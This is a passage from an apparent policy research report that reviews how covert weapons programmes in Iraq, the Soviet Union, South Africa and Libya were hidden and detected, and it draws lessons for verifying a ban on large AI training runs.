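By the mid-1990s Iraq no longer had the weapons stocks that inspectors were looking for. It had destroyed most of its prohibited weapons in the summer of 1991, but without inspectors present and without giving them reliable records. It also lied about the details. In 1992, for example, it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles when it had destroyed 83, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the number to hide its work on building its own missiles. Inspectors therefore had no good way to tell which weapons Iraq had destroyed and which it had kept. In 1999 UNSCOM wrote that it could not compare the biological weapons Iraq had produced with those it had used or destroyed, because it had no firm figures for either.

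UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995) records the August interview in which Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical and missile weapons, and called the inspectors "very effective". But Kamel also said that Iraq had kept blueprints and hidden two missile launchers, and he was inconsistent about when the weapons were destroyed, so someone who already believed that Iraq was cheating could find support in the same interview.

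Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until 27 November 2002. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Iraq had biological weapons, had restarted its nuclear programme, was making chemical weapons again and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them. The WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to examine the failure, wrote that "these assessments were all wrong".

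The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for the weapons. It had 1,750 staff and visited 1,200 suspect sites, according to Senator Carl Levin in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005). The group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam wanted to rebuild it once sanctions ended.

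Iraq's earlier deception explains much of the mistake. A 2006 CIA review, quoted by the website PJ Media (2012), found that Iraq's statements were mostly accurate by the end of 1995, and that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed. Because they had missed so much before 1991, they read ambiguous evidence as proof of more hiding. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* gives an example. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited an intercepted order to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared as evidence that Iraq was concealing weapons. A later Pentagon study concluded that the Americans had misread the order, and that the soldiers were trying to clear out leftovers of the old programmes.

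Saddam was partly to blame. Senator John Warner, the committee's chairman, said at the same hearing that the Survey Group's evidence showed Saddam had deliberately created doubt about whether Iraq had the weapons, partly to deter its neighbours. Iran was the main neighbour he wanted to deter. A government that wants its enemies to think it might have such weapons cannot easily convince inspectors that it doesn't.

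The inspectors who returned in November 2002 judged Iraq more accurately than the intelligence agencies had. By early March 2003 the IAEA had told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but this did not stop the war. Under an AI ban, a government could also be wrongly suspected if it had sold, scrapped or lost chips without keeping records. It would need some way to show that it was not hiding them, which would be especially hard for a country that had cheated before.

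### What the Additional Protocol changed

The nuclear discoveries of 1991 led the IAEA to reform its ordinary inspections. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a country's existing inspection agreement. The protocol shifted some of the inspectors' attention from known material to signs of undeclared work.

A state with a Protocol in force must report its nuclear material and also describe every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and its manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit such places at a day's notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can take environmental samples there and ask to take them elsewhere. The agency compares all this with satellite images, trade data and tips from governments to look for inconsistencies.

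The IAEA has argued that inspectors with this authority would have stopped Iraq from carrying out most of its secret activities in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That seems right, because Iraq would have had to describe each building there and let inspectors check. It's less clear that the authority would have worked at Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory, because inspectors would still have needed some reason to go there.

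The record since then is encouraging but limited. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older inspections repeatedly missed undeclared sites, while the system with Additional Protocols has had no known major failure. But Baker counts at most a few serious attempts to cheat against the strongest systems, and that count would not include undiscovered programmes. Additional Protocols are also voluntary, so a government planning to cheat can decline to sign one.

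Baker recommends that an AI agreement start with a limited inspection system whose powers can grow quickly, since all the strongest nuclear systems replaced weaker ones. Speed would matter more than it did for the IAEA, because a hidden training run could be over in less than a year. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA took six years to adopt the Protocol and then had to persuade countries to sign it one at a time.

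## How did the Soviet Union keep a banned biological weapons programme secret for so long?

Inspectors could search almost anywhere in Iraq because it had lost a war, but nobody had that power over the Soviet Union. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and went on developing biological weapons for about twenty years. Western governments strongly suspected this by 1980, but they learned how big the programme was only when one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

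The Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries no way to check whether the Soviet Union was complying. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain had drafted a version with on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both from the final text. By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the programme, interviewed about a dozen of its former scientists (Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*).

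One reason may be that Soviet officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. The United States announced the end of its programme in November 1969 and destroyed its weapons in front of journalists. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how a Soviet delegation toured the former American laboratories in August 1972 and its leader complained that the visit was superficial.

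The FBI and the US Army had also used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme continued. They stopped in mid-1971, after the National Security Council found out. Leitenberg doubts that the deception affected the Soviet decision, partly because there is no mention of it in the Central Committee papers researchers have obtained. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. Under an AI ban without inspections, each side could just as easily assume that the other was cheating.

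### The civilian cover

The expanded programme depended on genetic engineering, a field in which no Soviet defence industry ministry worked. In 1973 and 1974 the government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation and did make some medicines. Christopher Davis, who had worked on the case as a British intelligence analyst, estimates in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its sites. In 1974 the government also ordered a drive to develop biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, which would have given outsiders an innocent explanation for a series of new institutes.

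Estimates of the programme's size vary, partly because they count different things. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 research and production facilities across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Davis counts 52 sites for Biopreparat alone, but some of those were workshops and garages. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* puts the whole workforce at 25,000 to 32,000. Davis thinks Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height and the military laboratories another 15,000. Even the lowest workforce estimate, 25,000, is close to the estimate for Iraq's nuclear programme.

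Davis puts the cost of Biopreparat at 1.5 billion roubles or more over its first 15 years. That was around $2 billion at official exchange rates, which overvalued the rouble, or perhaps $6 billion to $8 billion in today's money. A site for a 10²⁷ FLOP run would cost very roughly the same.

Biopreparat's staff officially knew only what their clearance allowed, according to University of Maryland (2013) slides presenting Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work. Staff with some clearance heard that it also worked on defences against biological attack, which the treaty allows. Only those with the highest clearance officially knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 people had this clearance.

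Many more staff must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradski, a senior scientist in the programme, remarked that only a child could have failed to understand its purpose. But the staff had reasons to accept the work. KGB officers told them that the United States was doing the same, and Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. The newspaper Pravda reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles containing its main prohibitions.

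The programme was also secret from most of the Soviet government, so few officials could have given it away, even by accident. Zilinskas explains that it had a higher classification than even the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. Between 1990 and 1993, American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, and the word "biological" appears nowhere in it.

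### From rumour to proof

Outsiders had good grounds for suspicion almost ten years before they had reliable knowledge, and the public waited longer still.

| Date | Evidence | What it gave outsiders | Time since the treaty took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1980 | American agencies link an anthrax outbreak to a military site | Suspicion within governments | 5 years |
| Late 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik defects to Britain | Knowledge within intelligence services | Over 14 years |
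| Spring 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits the programme | Public confirmation | 17 years |
| November 1994 | Scientists trace the outbreak to the military site | Independent public proof of the leak | Nearly 20 years |

The outbreak began in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals (now Yekaterinburg). Maintenance staff at a military laboratory had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent, and anthrax spores escaped over the city. At least 68 people died. The exact number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

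News of the accident took six months to reach the West. In October 1979, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident. The CIA had heard a similar rumour, but judged that month that there was not enough evidence to blame a weapons site. More detail came out early in 1980.

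As the reports came in, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister. The United States had recorded these signs of the accident at the time, but nobody recognised them until a rumour led analysts to look in the right place. That took most of a year, which is long enough to finish a large AI training run.

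In March 1980 a committee of American intelligence agencies concluded that there was a "high probability" of an active biological weapons programme at the Sverdlovsk site. The State Department accepted that the accident there involved weapons stocks, but disagreed with the conclusion because it saw too little evidence of current production. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* also mentions that the site had "long been suspected". Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* therefore goes too far in claiming that Western analysts had missed every clue before the accident. They suspected this one site but did not know about the network behind it.

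The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The cover story was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence at the CIA's request and doubted the official American view. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

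Meselson turned out to be wrong, but the doubts were reasonable. Much of the intelligence was second-hand. The same agencies had also accused the Soviet Union's allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, had found that charge unsubstantiated, which made the agencies' true accusation harder to believe.

Russia let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The team interviewed survivors and families, examined autopsy samples and worked out where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site to the edge of the city, and that livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak, and contaminated meat was very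 unlikely to have caused deaths in a straight line downwind.

This proved where the anthrax came from, but not what it was for. Meselson estimated that very little had escaped, so the laboratory could have been doing only defensive research. American government experts thought the amount was far larger.

Suspicion did not stop the programme either. After the accident, the Soviet government moved anthrax production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. American officials learned the plant's full extent only in 1995, when independent Kazakhstan let them in.

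### Two defectors and a staged visit

Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in late October 1989. The programme he described was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Davis attributes the underestimate partly to Western governments' focus on nuclear weapons and their decisions after 1972 to close intelligence desks and cut budgets for biological threats.

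Britain and the United States kept what they had learned about a huge treaty violation from most of the public for more than two years. Their ambassadors in Moscow delivered a private protest on 14 May 1990, which *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) documents from Kremlin papers. Pasechnik's name did not appear in the British press until January 1993, according to The Spectator (1993), which printed it.

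Soviet leaders continued to deny the programme. In June 1990 Margaret Thatcher raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011), he replied that there were apparently facilities in this field, "but not quite in this direction". Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions on which senior American and British officials pressed Gorbachev or the foreign minister, without success.

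In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, but it backed down the next day after the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before. Hoffman also found that officials lied to Gorbachev about parts of the programme's history. The University of Maryland slides quote a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, as saying "I know that none of what is written here is true" about a written denial he had received from Biopreparat's deputy head.

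Western leaders could have exposed the programme, but they wanted Gorbachev to stay in power. He was negotiating German reunification and large cuts in other weapons while losing control at home. A government that detected a rival state's secret AI project might also keep quiet if it needed that state's cooperation on something else.

In January 1991 a British and American team made the first visits to Biopreparat sites, also in secret. The Soviet hosts had cleaned the production tanks and stripped some of the laboratories, and they evaded questions. The visitors left more suspicious, but the hosts had admitted nothing. The visitors already knew from Pasechnik what to look for, so they would have needed the right to arrive unannounced, take samples and see records more than they needed better information.

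The prospect of inspections had some effect. According to the Maryland slides, the Politburo discussed destroying its biological weapons stocks as early as November 1986, because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring inspectors to Soviet sites. But it meant to keep the rest of the programme, and officials repeatedly delayed the destruction.

The denials ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Yeltsin admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and to a Russian newspaper that spring. In September Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain that promised access to military sites. A minister told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by January 1994 (Hansard, 1994). Russia never opened its three main military laboratories, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that they were still closed. Russian officials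 have since gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat who had delivered the denial to Karpov, left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. In his 1999 memoir, he describes touring former American weapons sites in December 1991 and realising that the KGB's claims about a secret American programme were false. The memoir is the most detailed public account from inside the programme, though it isn't reliable on every point. Alibek and Davis both thought the Soviet Union had biological warheads for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence of them.

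### The chemist who went to the newspapers

A secret Soviet nerve-agent programme came to light differently. From the early 1970s, a state chemical institute in Moscow developed a new family of nerve agents, later called Novichok. No treaty then banned possessing chemical weapons, but in 1987 Gorbachev said that the Soviet Union had stopped making them, and in 1989 it agreed to exchange data on its stocks with the United States. The institute still kept working on new agents.

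Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute, checked that foreign spies could not detect its work from outside. He disclosed the programme in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991, but few people noticed. A second article, written with the chemist Lev Fyodorov in September 1992, got much more attention, and the authorities arrested Mirzayanov the following month. They more or less confirmed the story by prosecuting him for revealing state secrets, then dropped the case in 1994.

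The programme had lasted about twenty years before anyone described it in public, and Mirzayanov spoke out only when the Soviet system was collapsing. His disclosure came just too late for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Negotiators had finished the text that month, and its lists of chemicals that members must declare did not include the new agents. Members added them only in 2019, after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. An AI treaty that defined forbidden training too narrowly could also fail to cover new methods.

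### How much of this applies to AI

Civilian cover would work at least as well for AI, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing. A covert project could also adapt Biopreparat's second cover story, about defensive research, by telling most of its staff that they were working on safety research or smaller training runs, which an AI ban would probably still permit.

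Being a great power would also help a state hide AI development under a ban. The Soviet Union refused access to Sverdlovsk for more than a decade after the first accusations and, unlike Iraq, could have vetoed any formal complaint in the Security Council.

Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, and the first major defector came forward more than 14 years after the treaty took effect, which suggests that a large secret project may not leak quickly. But the Soviet Union controlled travel, the press and scientific contact with foreigners far more tightly than most countries with advanced AI industries do now, so insiders today might find it easier to talk.

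The two cases differ more clearly in their equipment. A biological weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory, and it needs far less electricity than a data centre built for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the data centre would be easier for inspectors to detect. But a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs so little power that inspectors enforcing a limit that low would face something closer to the problem of detecting the Soviet programme.

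Most of the AI proposals with numerical limits also include some form of inspection and hardware register. The Biological Weapons Convention had neither, so the Soviet case is strong evidence that a great power can cheat on an unverified ban for many years, but much weaker evidence that it could do so under a verified one.

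## What do South Africa's and Libya's secret programmes show about smaller states?

South Africa and Libya had far fewer resources than the Soviet Union, which could hide its programme behind closed institutes, a controlled press and a Security Council veto. South Africa made its own bomb material and built six nuclear weapons. Libya bought almost everything for its nuclear programme from a smuggling network, and after two decades it had not enriched any uranium. Most governments that wanted to train a banned AI model would be closer to Libya's position, because they would have to buy their chips.

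### South Africa's own enrichment plant

South Africa mines uranium, and in 1970 its government announced that it would enrich some for commercial use. The enrichment plant was therefore public, and only its main purpose was secret. Stumpf (1995), who ran the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, recounts that South African engineers developed the enrichment method themselves and produced the first highly enriched uranium in January 1978. South Africa stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991, as a state might stay outside an AI ban, so international inspectors had no right to visit the plant before then.

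The programme relied partly on foreign equipment. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, South Africa bought machine tools, furnaces, valves and instruments through secret purchasing networks in Europe and the United States. These purchases broke the sanctions against apartheid, but few of the goods were on nuclear export control lists. When South Africa couldn't get a part abroad, its engineers could usually make it.

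Stumpf puts the programme's total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost most of its value since the early 1980s, so in dollars of the time the programme probably cost at least twice as much. Even so, Iraq may have spent ten times more without getting a bomb. The weapons workshops never cost more than about 25 million rand a year to run, so most of the money presumably went on enrichment.

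The workshops employed about 100 people in the early 1980s, only 20 of whom built the weapons. By 1989 they employed 300. These figures exclude the people who ran the enrichment plant, but the group that knew about the weapons was far smaller than in the Iraqi or Soviet programmes.

### The test site and the unexplained flash

In 1975 South Africa began work on two nuclear test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. Soviet intelligence detected the preparations in the summer of 1977, apparently by satellite, and alerted the United States in early August. American intelligence soon confirmed this. France, which was supplying South Africa with nuclear power reactors, warned of "grave consequences" if South Africa went ahead with a test. South Africa abandoned the site within weeks.

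Satellites may not have been the only way the programme was detected. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer arrested as a Soviet spy in 1982, told the Institute for Science and International Security that Soviet officials had already shown the Americans evidence of the programme in 1976. The foreign governments expected a nuclear explosion, but they seem to have been wrong. South African officials later said they had planned only a rehearsal with no bomb material, which is plausible because the enrichment plant had not yet produced any.

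How long the programme had gone undetected depends on when it began. South Africa approved secret research in 1971, supposedly into explosives for mining. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that dates the weapons programme to 1973, while President F. W. de Klerk later said it began in 1974. Stumpf maintains that the official aim was peaceful until about 1977. The programme therefore went undetected for six years at most, and for hardly any time on Stumpf's account.

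The discovery of South Africa's Kalahari test site led to the site's closure but did not stop the nuclear programme. The country completed its first nuclear device in November 1979 and five more by the end of 1989. Pabian (1995) judges that the discovery removed most doubts about South Africa's intentions and left only its progress in question. Most analysts in the 1980s assumed that the programme existed, according to the preface to Kelley's *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020).

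South Africa could tolerate such suspicion because its strategy was to neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would tell Western governments about the weapons privately. If they still did not help, it would reveal the weapons publicly or test one.

Foreign pressure may even have backfired. The United States stopped supplying fuel for a South African research reactor in the mid-1970s, although the reactor was under international inspection. Stumpf argues that this and later penalties pushed the country towards the bomb and lost the Americans what little influence they had. His argument is stronger if the weapons programme began in 1977, as he claims, than if it began in 1974, before the fuel cut-off. Even so, if a regime denies AI chips to outsiders, some of them will probably try to make their own.

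On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic of the kind that atmospheric nuclear explosions produce. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not caused by a nuclear explosion. Many intelligence analysts disagreed, and experts still argue about it.

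Stumpf denies that South Africa was involved, alone or with anyone else. The best evidence for this is that South Africa's first device was ready only in November, two months after the flash. That makes a South African bomb unlikely, but it does not rule out help with another country's test. Stumpf adds that South African stations measured no fallout, but this is weaker evidence because the accused government ran the stations. Governments had a satellite built to detect atmospheric tests and still could not agree on whether anyone had broken the 1963 ban on them.

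### Disarming in secret

By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, so South Africa no longer faced the threat that had led it to build the bomb. De Klerk became president that September and ordered the weapons dismantled in February 1990. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and by early September all the bomb uranium was back at the Atomic Energy Corporation. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until 24 March 1993.

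The treaty did not oblige a new member to describe weapons it had already dismantled. Stumpf told the Institute for Science and International Security that the government feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. But by late 1992, newspapers had reported the uranium stockpile, and the African National Congress was accusing the government of hiding some of it. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that de Klerk ordered the programme's documents destroyed on 17 March and that staff finished on 23 March, the day before the speech.

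### Checking that nothing was missing

South Africa's first declaration, in October 1991, included a large stock of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could weigh the declared uranium, but they also had to find out whether the country had made more and kept it undeclared. After the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's members asked for an investigation into whether South Africa's declaration was complete.

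The team used two methods. One was a balance of uranium-235, the isotope that an enrichment plant concentrates in its product. The rest of it ends up in a much larger amount of waste, so the totals should match:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + losses

The waste was the problem. According to Stumpf, it filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material did, but the plant had never measured it accurately because it was worth so little. For example, if the waste held 1,000 kg of uranium-235 and the measurements could be wrong by 5%, the total would be uncertain by 50 kg, twice the 25 kg that the IAEA assumes a first uranium bomb needs.

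The other method was to work out how much the plant could have produced. Inspectors examined thousands of operating records, including data on breakdowns, electricity use and which sections were running. The records showed, for example, that the plant made no enriched uranium between August 1979 and July 1981 because of technical problems. To hide extra production, South Africa would have had to falsify several sets of records consistently over many years. Inspectors could similarly use a data centre's electricity records to estimate how much computation its chips had done.

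The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anything was missing, but the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants had unexplained discrepancies. A year later, the IAEA's team had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the plant that made the bomb material, mainly by going back through the records with the plant's staff. The team thought it "reasonable to conclude" that South Africa had declared everything the plant could have made.

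De Klerk's disclosure let inspectors trace the uranium to the weapons workshops and back. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* attributes the improved accounts partly to including the uranium that had gone into the weapons.

Some uncertainty remained. The IAEA gave no figure for the discrepancy in either report, and it left the second plant, which made reactor fuel, for later. The weapons programme had kept no records of the ordinary and depleted uranium it received. It took the IAEA until 2010 to formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, measuring some of the enriched waste took until 2012.

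The team had also failed to recognise a site built for nuclear tests, which was much easier to see than a few kilograms of uranium. In 1992, acting on a tip, it visited the Kalahari site and found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor. The air force said it used the building as a store and workshop. The inspectors took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear testing, which was true, since South Africa had never tested a bomb there. But Stumpf mentions that South Africa put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the test shafts in 1987, and this was almost certainly the same building. The inspectors did not learn what the site was for until South Africa told them.

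This was close to the best case for inspectors. The government cooperated, the main plant had already closed, and most of the production records had survived by luck, since the rules required keeping only five years' worth. The investigation still took 21 months, and its conclusion was reasonable rather than certain. Kelley, an American weapons engineer who took part in the 1993 visits, adds that the IAEA later lost most of its daily records of those visits, and that a clerk destroyed some of the missing files soon after they were found.

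### Project Coast

South Africa also had a secret chemical and biological weapons programme, Project Coast, which the military started in 1981. Gould (2005), in *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, writes that it aimed to provide crowd-control agents, poisons for assassinating opponents of apartheid, and protective equipment for soldiers in Angola. The military doctor Wouter Basson ran it with little supervision. South Africa had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975, so, unlike the nuclear programme, the biological work broke a treaty.

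Gould dates the end of the programme to 1993, while *Verification and Transparency*, by Rappert, Tandwa and Gould, gives 1995. British and American officials had privately raised concerns by 1994, but the public learned the details largely by accident. In January 1997 police arrested Basson in a drugs case and found trunks full of the project's documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the crimes of the apartheid era, then held an inquiry. Gould and Folb both took part in it (*The South African Chemical and Biological Warfare Program*, 2000). Basson's criminal trial produced more evidence, although the court acquitted him in 2002.

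Project Coast took about 16 years to become public knowledge, and did so only after apartheid had ended. It needed neither a huge plant nor a test site, so there was little for satellites to detect. No international body has ever checked how South Africa dismantled it.

### What Libya bought

Libya promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975, and it accepted IAEA inspections in 1980. It tried to enrich uranium anyway, at first with the help of a foreign expert who left in 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, and a plant needs thousands of them connected in groups called cascades.

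The main seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. Khan later turned Pakistan's network of foreign suppliers into a business selling to other countries. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), Khan first offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya declined because it considered the technology too difficult for its industry and scientists.

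| Date | What Libya got from the network | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1991 | Information on an older centrifuge | Libya decided it was not worth the price |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more | One ran successfully by October 2000, but Libya never completed a cascade |
| 2000–2003 | Two newer centrifuges, then many parts towards an order for 10,000 | The spinning parts never arrived |
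| 2001–2002 | Documents on designing and making a bomb | The IAEA found no sign that Libya had used them |

Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, and the usual estimates put the total at $100 million or more. That is at least half of what Stumpf says South Africa spent on its entire programme. Libya also bought a uranium-processing plant from a Japanese company in 1986 but never finished assembling it.

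The IAEA's inspectors did not uncover any of this before Libya admitted it. They were visiting Libya's declared research reactor at Tajura, but between 1984 and 1990 Libya ran unreported experiments there and separated plutonium from the material they produced. The quantities were tiny, which presumably made them hard to notice.

### How spies got inside the network

Western intelligence services learned about Libya's purchases through the sellers. They watched Khan's network for years before acting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*. Robert Einhorn, a senior State Department official until 2001, told the newspaper that the United States could have stopped the network at any time. Officials debated whether to stop it then or keep watching until they knew enough to destroy it completely, and "the case for waiting prevailed".

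Waiting gave the Western agencies a better picture, but Libya kept receiving equipment in the meantime. It also got the bomb documents, which Kelley says surprised the agencies despite their good view of the network.

The Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology* credits the breakthrough to the CIA's infiltration of a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts. In September 2003 American and British intelligence learned that the BBC China, a German-owned ship, was carrying thousands of these parts from Dubai to Libya. The German government and the shipping company helped divert it to Taranto in Italy, where officials seized the cargo in early October. The Daily Herald's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* reports that the parts were worth tens of millions of dollars and were not on the ship's manifest.

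The shipment was the factory's fourth, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* from RUSI, a British defence think tank. The search missed one container of centrifuge parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an inspectors' report cited by the Mail & Guardian.

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear programme. American officials called the seizure one of the reasons, and some also credited the invasion of Iraq that spring. Both explanations reflected well on the US government. The Washington Times (2004) reports that Libyan, American and British officials had been holding secret talks for months before the ship sailed. Libya also badly wanted an end to sanctions. The seizure therefore did not start the negotiations, though it probably made it harder for Libya to keep the programme while it negotiated.

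Libya then gave inspectors more access than it was required to. In 2008 the IAEA described Libya's account of its centrifuge purchases as "not inconsistent" with the evidence, a phrase the agency uses when it has too little information to confirm a claim but no credible evidence against it. Inspectors could not reconstruct some parts of the programme because Libya had kept so few records.

### The shells that Libya kept

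Libya bought its chemical weapons industry too. In 1988 the United States publicly accused it of building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. Libya insisted that the plant made medicines. West Germany at first doubted the American evidence, but early in 1989 newspapers identified a West German company, Imhausen-Chemie, as a main supplier, and a German court later convicted its head. As with the centrifuges, the programme could be traced through a foreign company whose staff and records Libya did not control.

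Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention early in 2004 as part of its renunciation. It declared mustard gas stored in bulk and began destroying it under international supervision. Rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011, and that November the new authorities declared more chemical weapons, including shells and bombs filled with mustard gas. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* puts the revised total of mustard gas at 26.3 tonnes. About 1.6 tonnes of that was in munitions, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013).

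Gaddafi's government had therefore declared about 94% of its mustard gas and kept back the part that was ready to use. Inspectors worked in Libya for seven years without learning of the hidden part, while governments were citing the country as a model of disarmament. The inspectors were checking the declared stock, and nobody had production records complete enough to show that 6% was missing. If a state declared 94,000 of its 100,000 AI chips, the remaining 6,000 could exceed the lowest proposed training limit in about five days.

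### Making the equipment or buying it

Libya's purchases of critical equipment gave outsiders many chances to discover its programme. RUSI estimates that a plant with 10,000 centrifuges needed about a million parts, and the IAEA traced the equipment and its suppliers to 13 countries. Khan had to expand the network to meet Libya's order, and according to openDemocracy, that growth was one of the things that alerted the CIA and MI6. South Africa's purchases were smaller and more scattered, and it already had the one indispensable plant by the time foreign governments were sure of its intentions.

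Libya failed partly because its programme was detected, but it also struggled with the technology. After about 20 years of trying to enrich uranium, it had machines but had not completed a cascade. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the finished plant could have made enough uranium for several bombs a year, but this assumes Libya could have run it. Even if the network had remained secret, Libya might have spent more money and still failed.

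AI chips would suit a buyer like Libya much better than centrifuge parts did. The chips arrive as finished products that many engineers know how to use, and manufacturers sell them to lawful customers in huge numbers. Smugglers have already got large quantities past American export controls. But Khan's suppliers could make centrifuge parts in ordinary machine shops, which would be impossible with advanced AI chips.

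The size of the order would probably matter a great deal. Libya received its first 20 centrifuges and parts for 200 more with no public sign of trouble, but its order for 10,000 helped bring down the network. This is only one case, but it suggests that a state could buy the thousand or so chips needed for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run much more safely than the 100,000 it would want for 10²⁷. Chips bought legally before a ban would not carry this risk unless sellers' records revealed them.

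Few governments could copy South Africa and make the equipment themselves. China comes closest. Its companies already produce AI chips, although they still depend on some foreign machinery. Cutting off China's imports would slow a covert project there but probably not stop it.

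## How often and how soon were secret weapons programmes found, and what did secrecy cost them?

South Africa's bomb programme stayed hidden for about three years and Libya's for about twenty. Syria, Iran and North Korea fall in between. Their secret nuclear sites were found after 1991, when inspectors and intelligence agencies had already learned from Iraq to look for undeclared plants.

### Syria, Iran and North Korea

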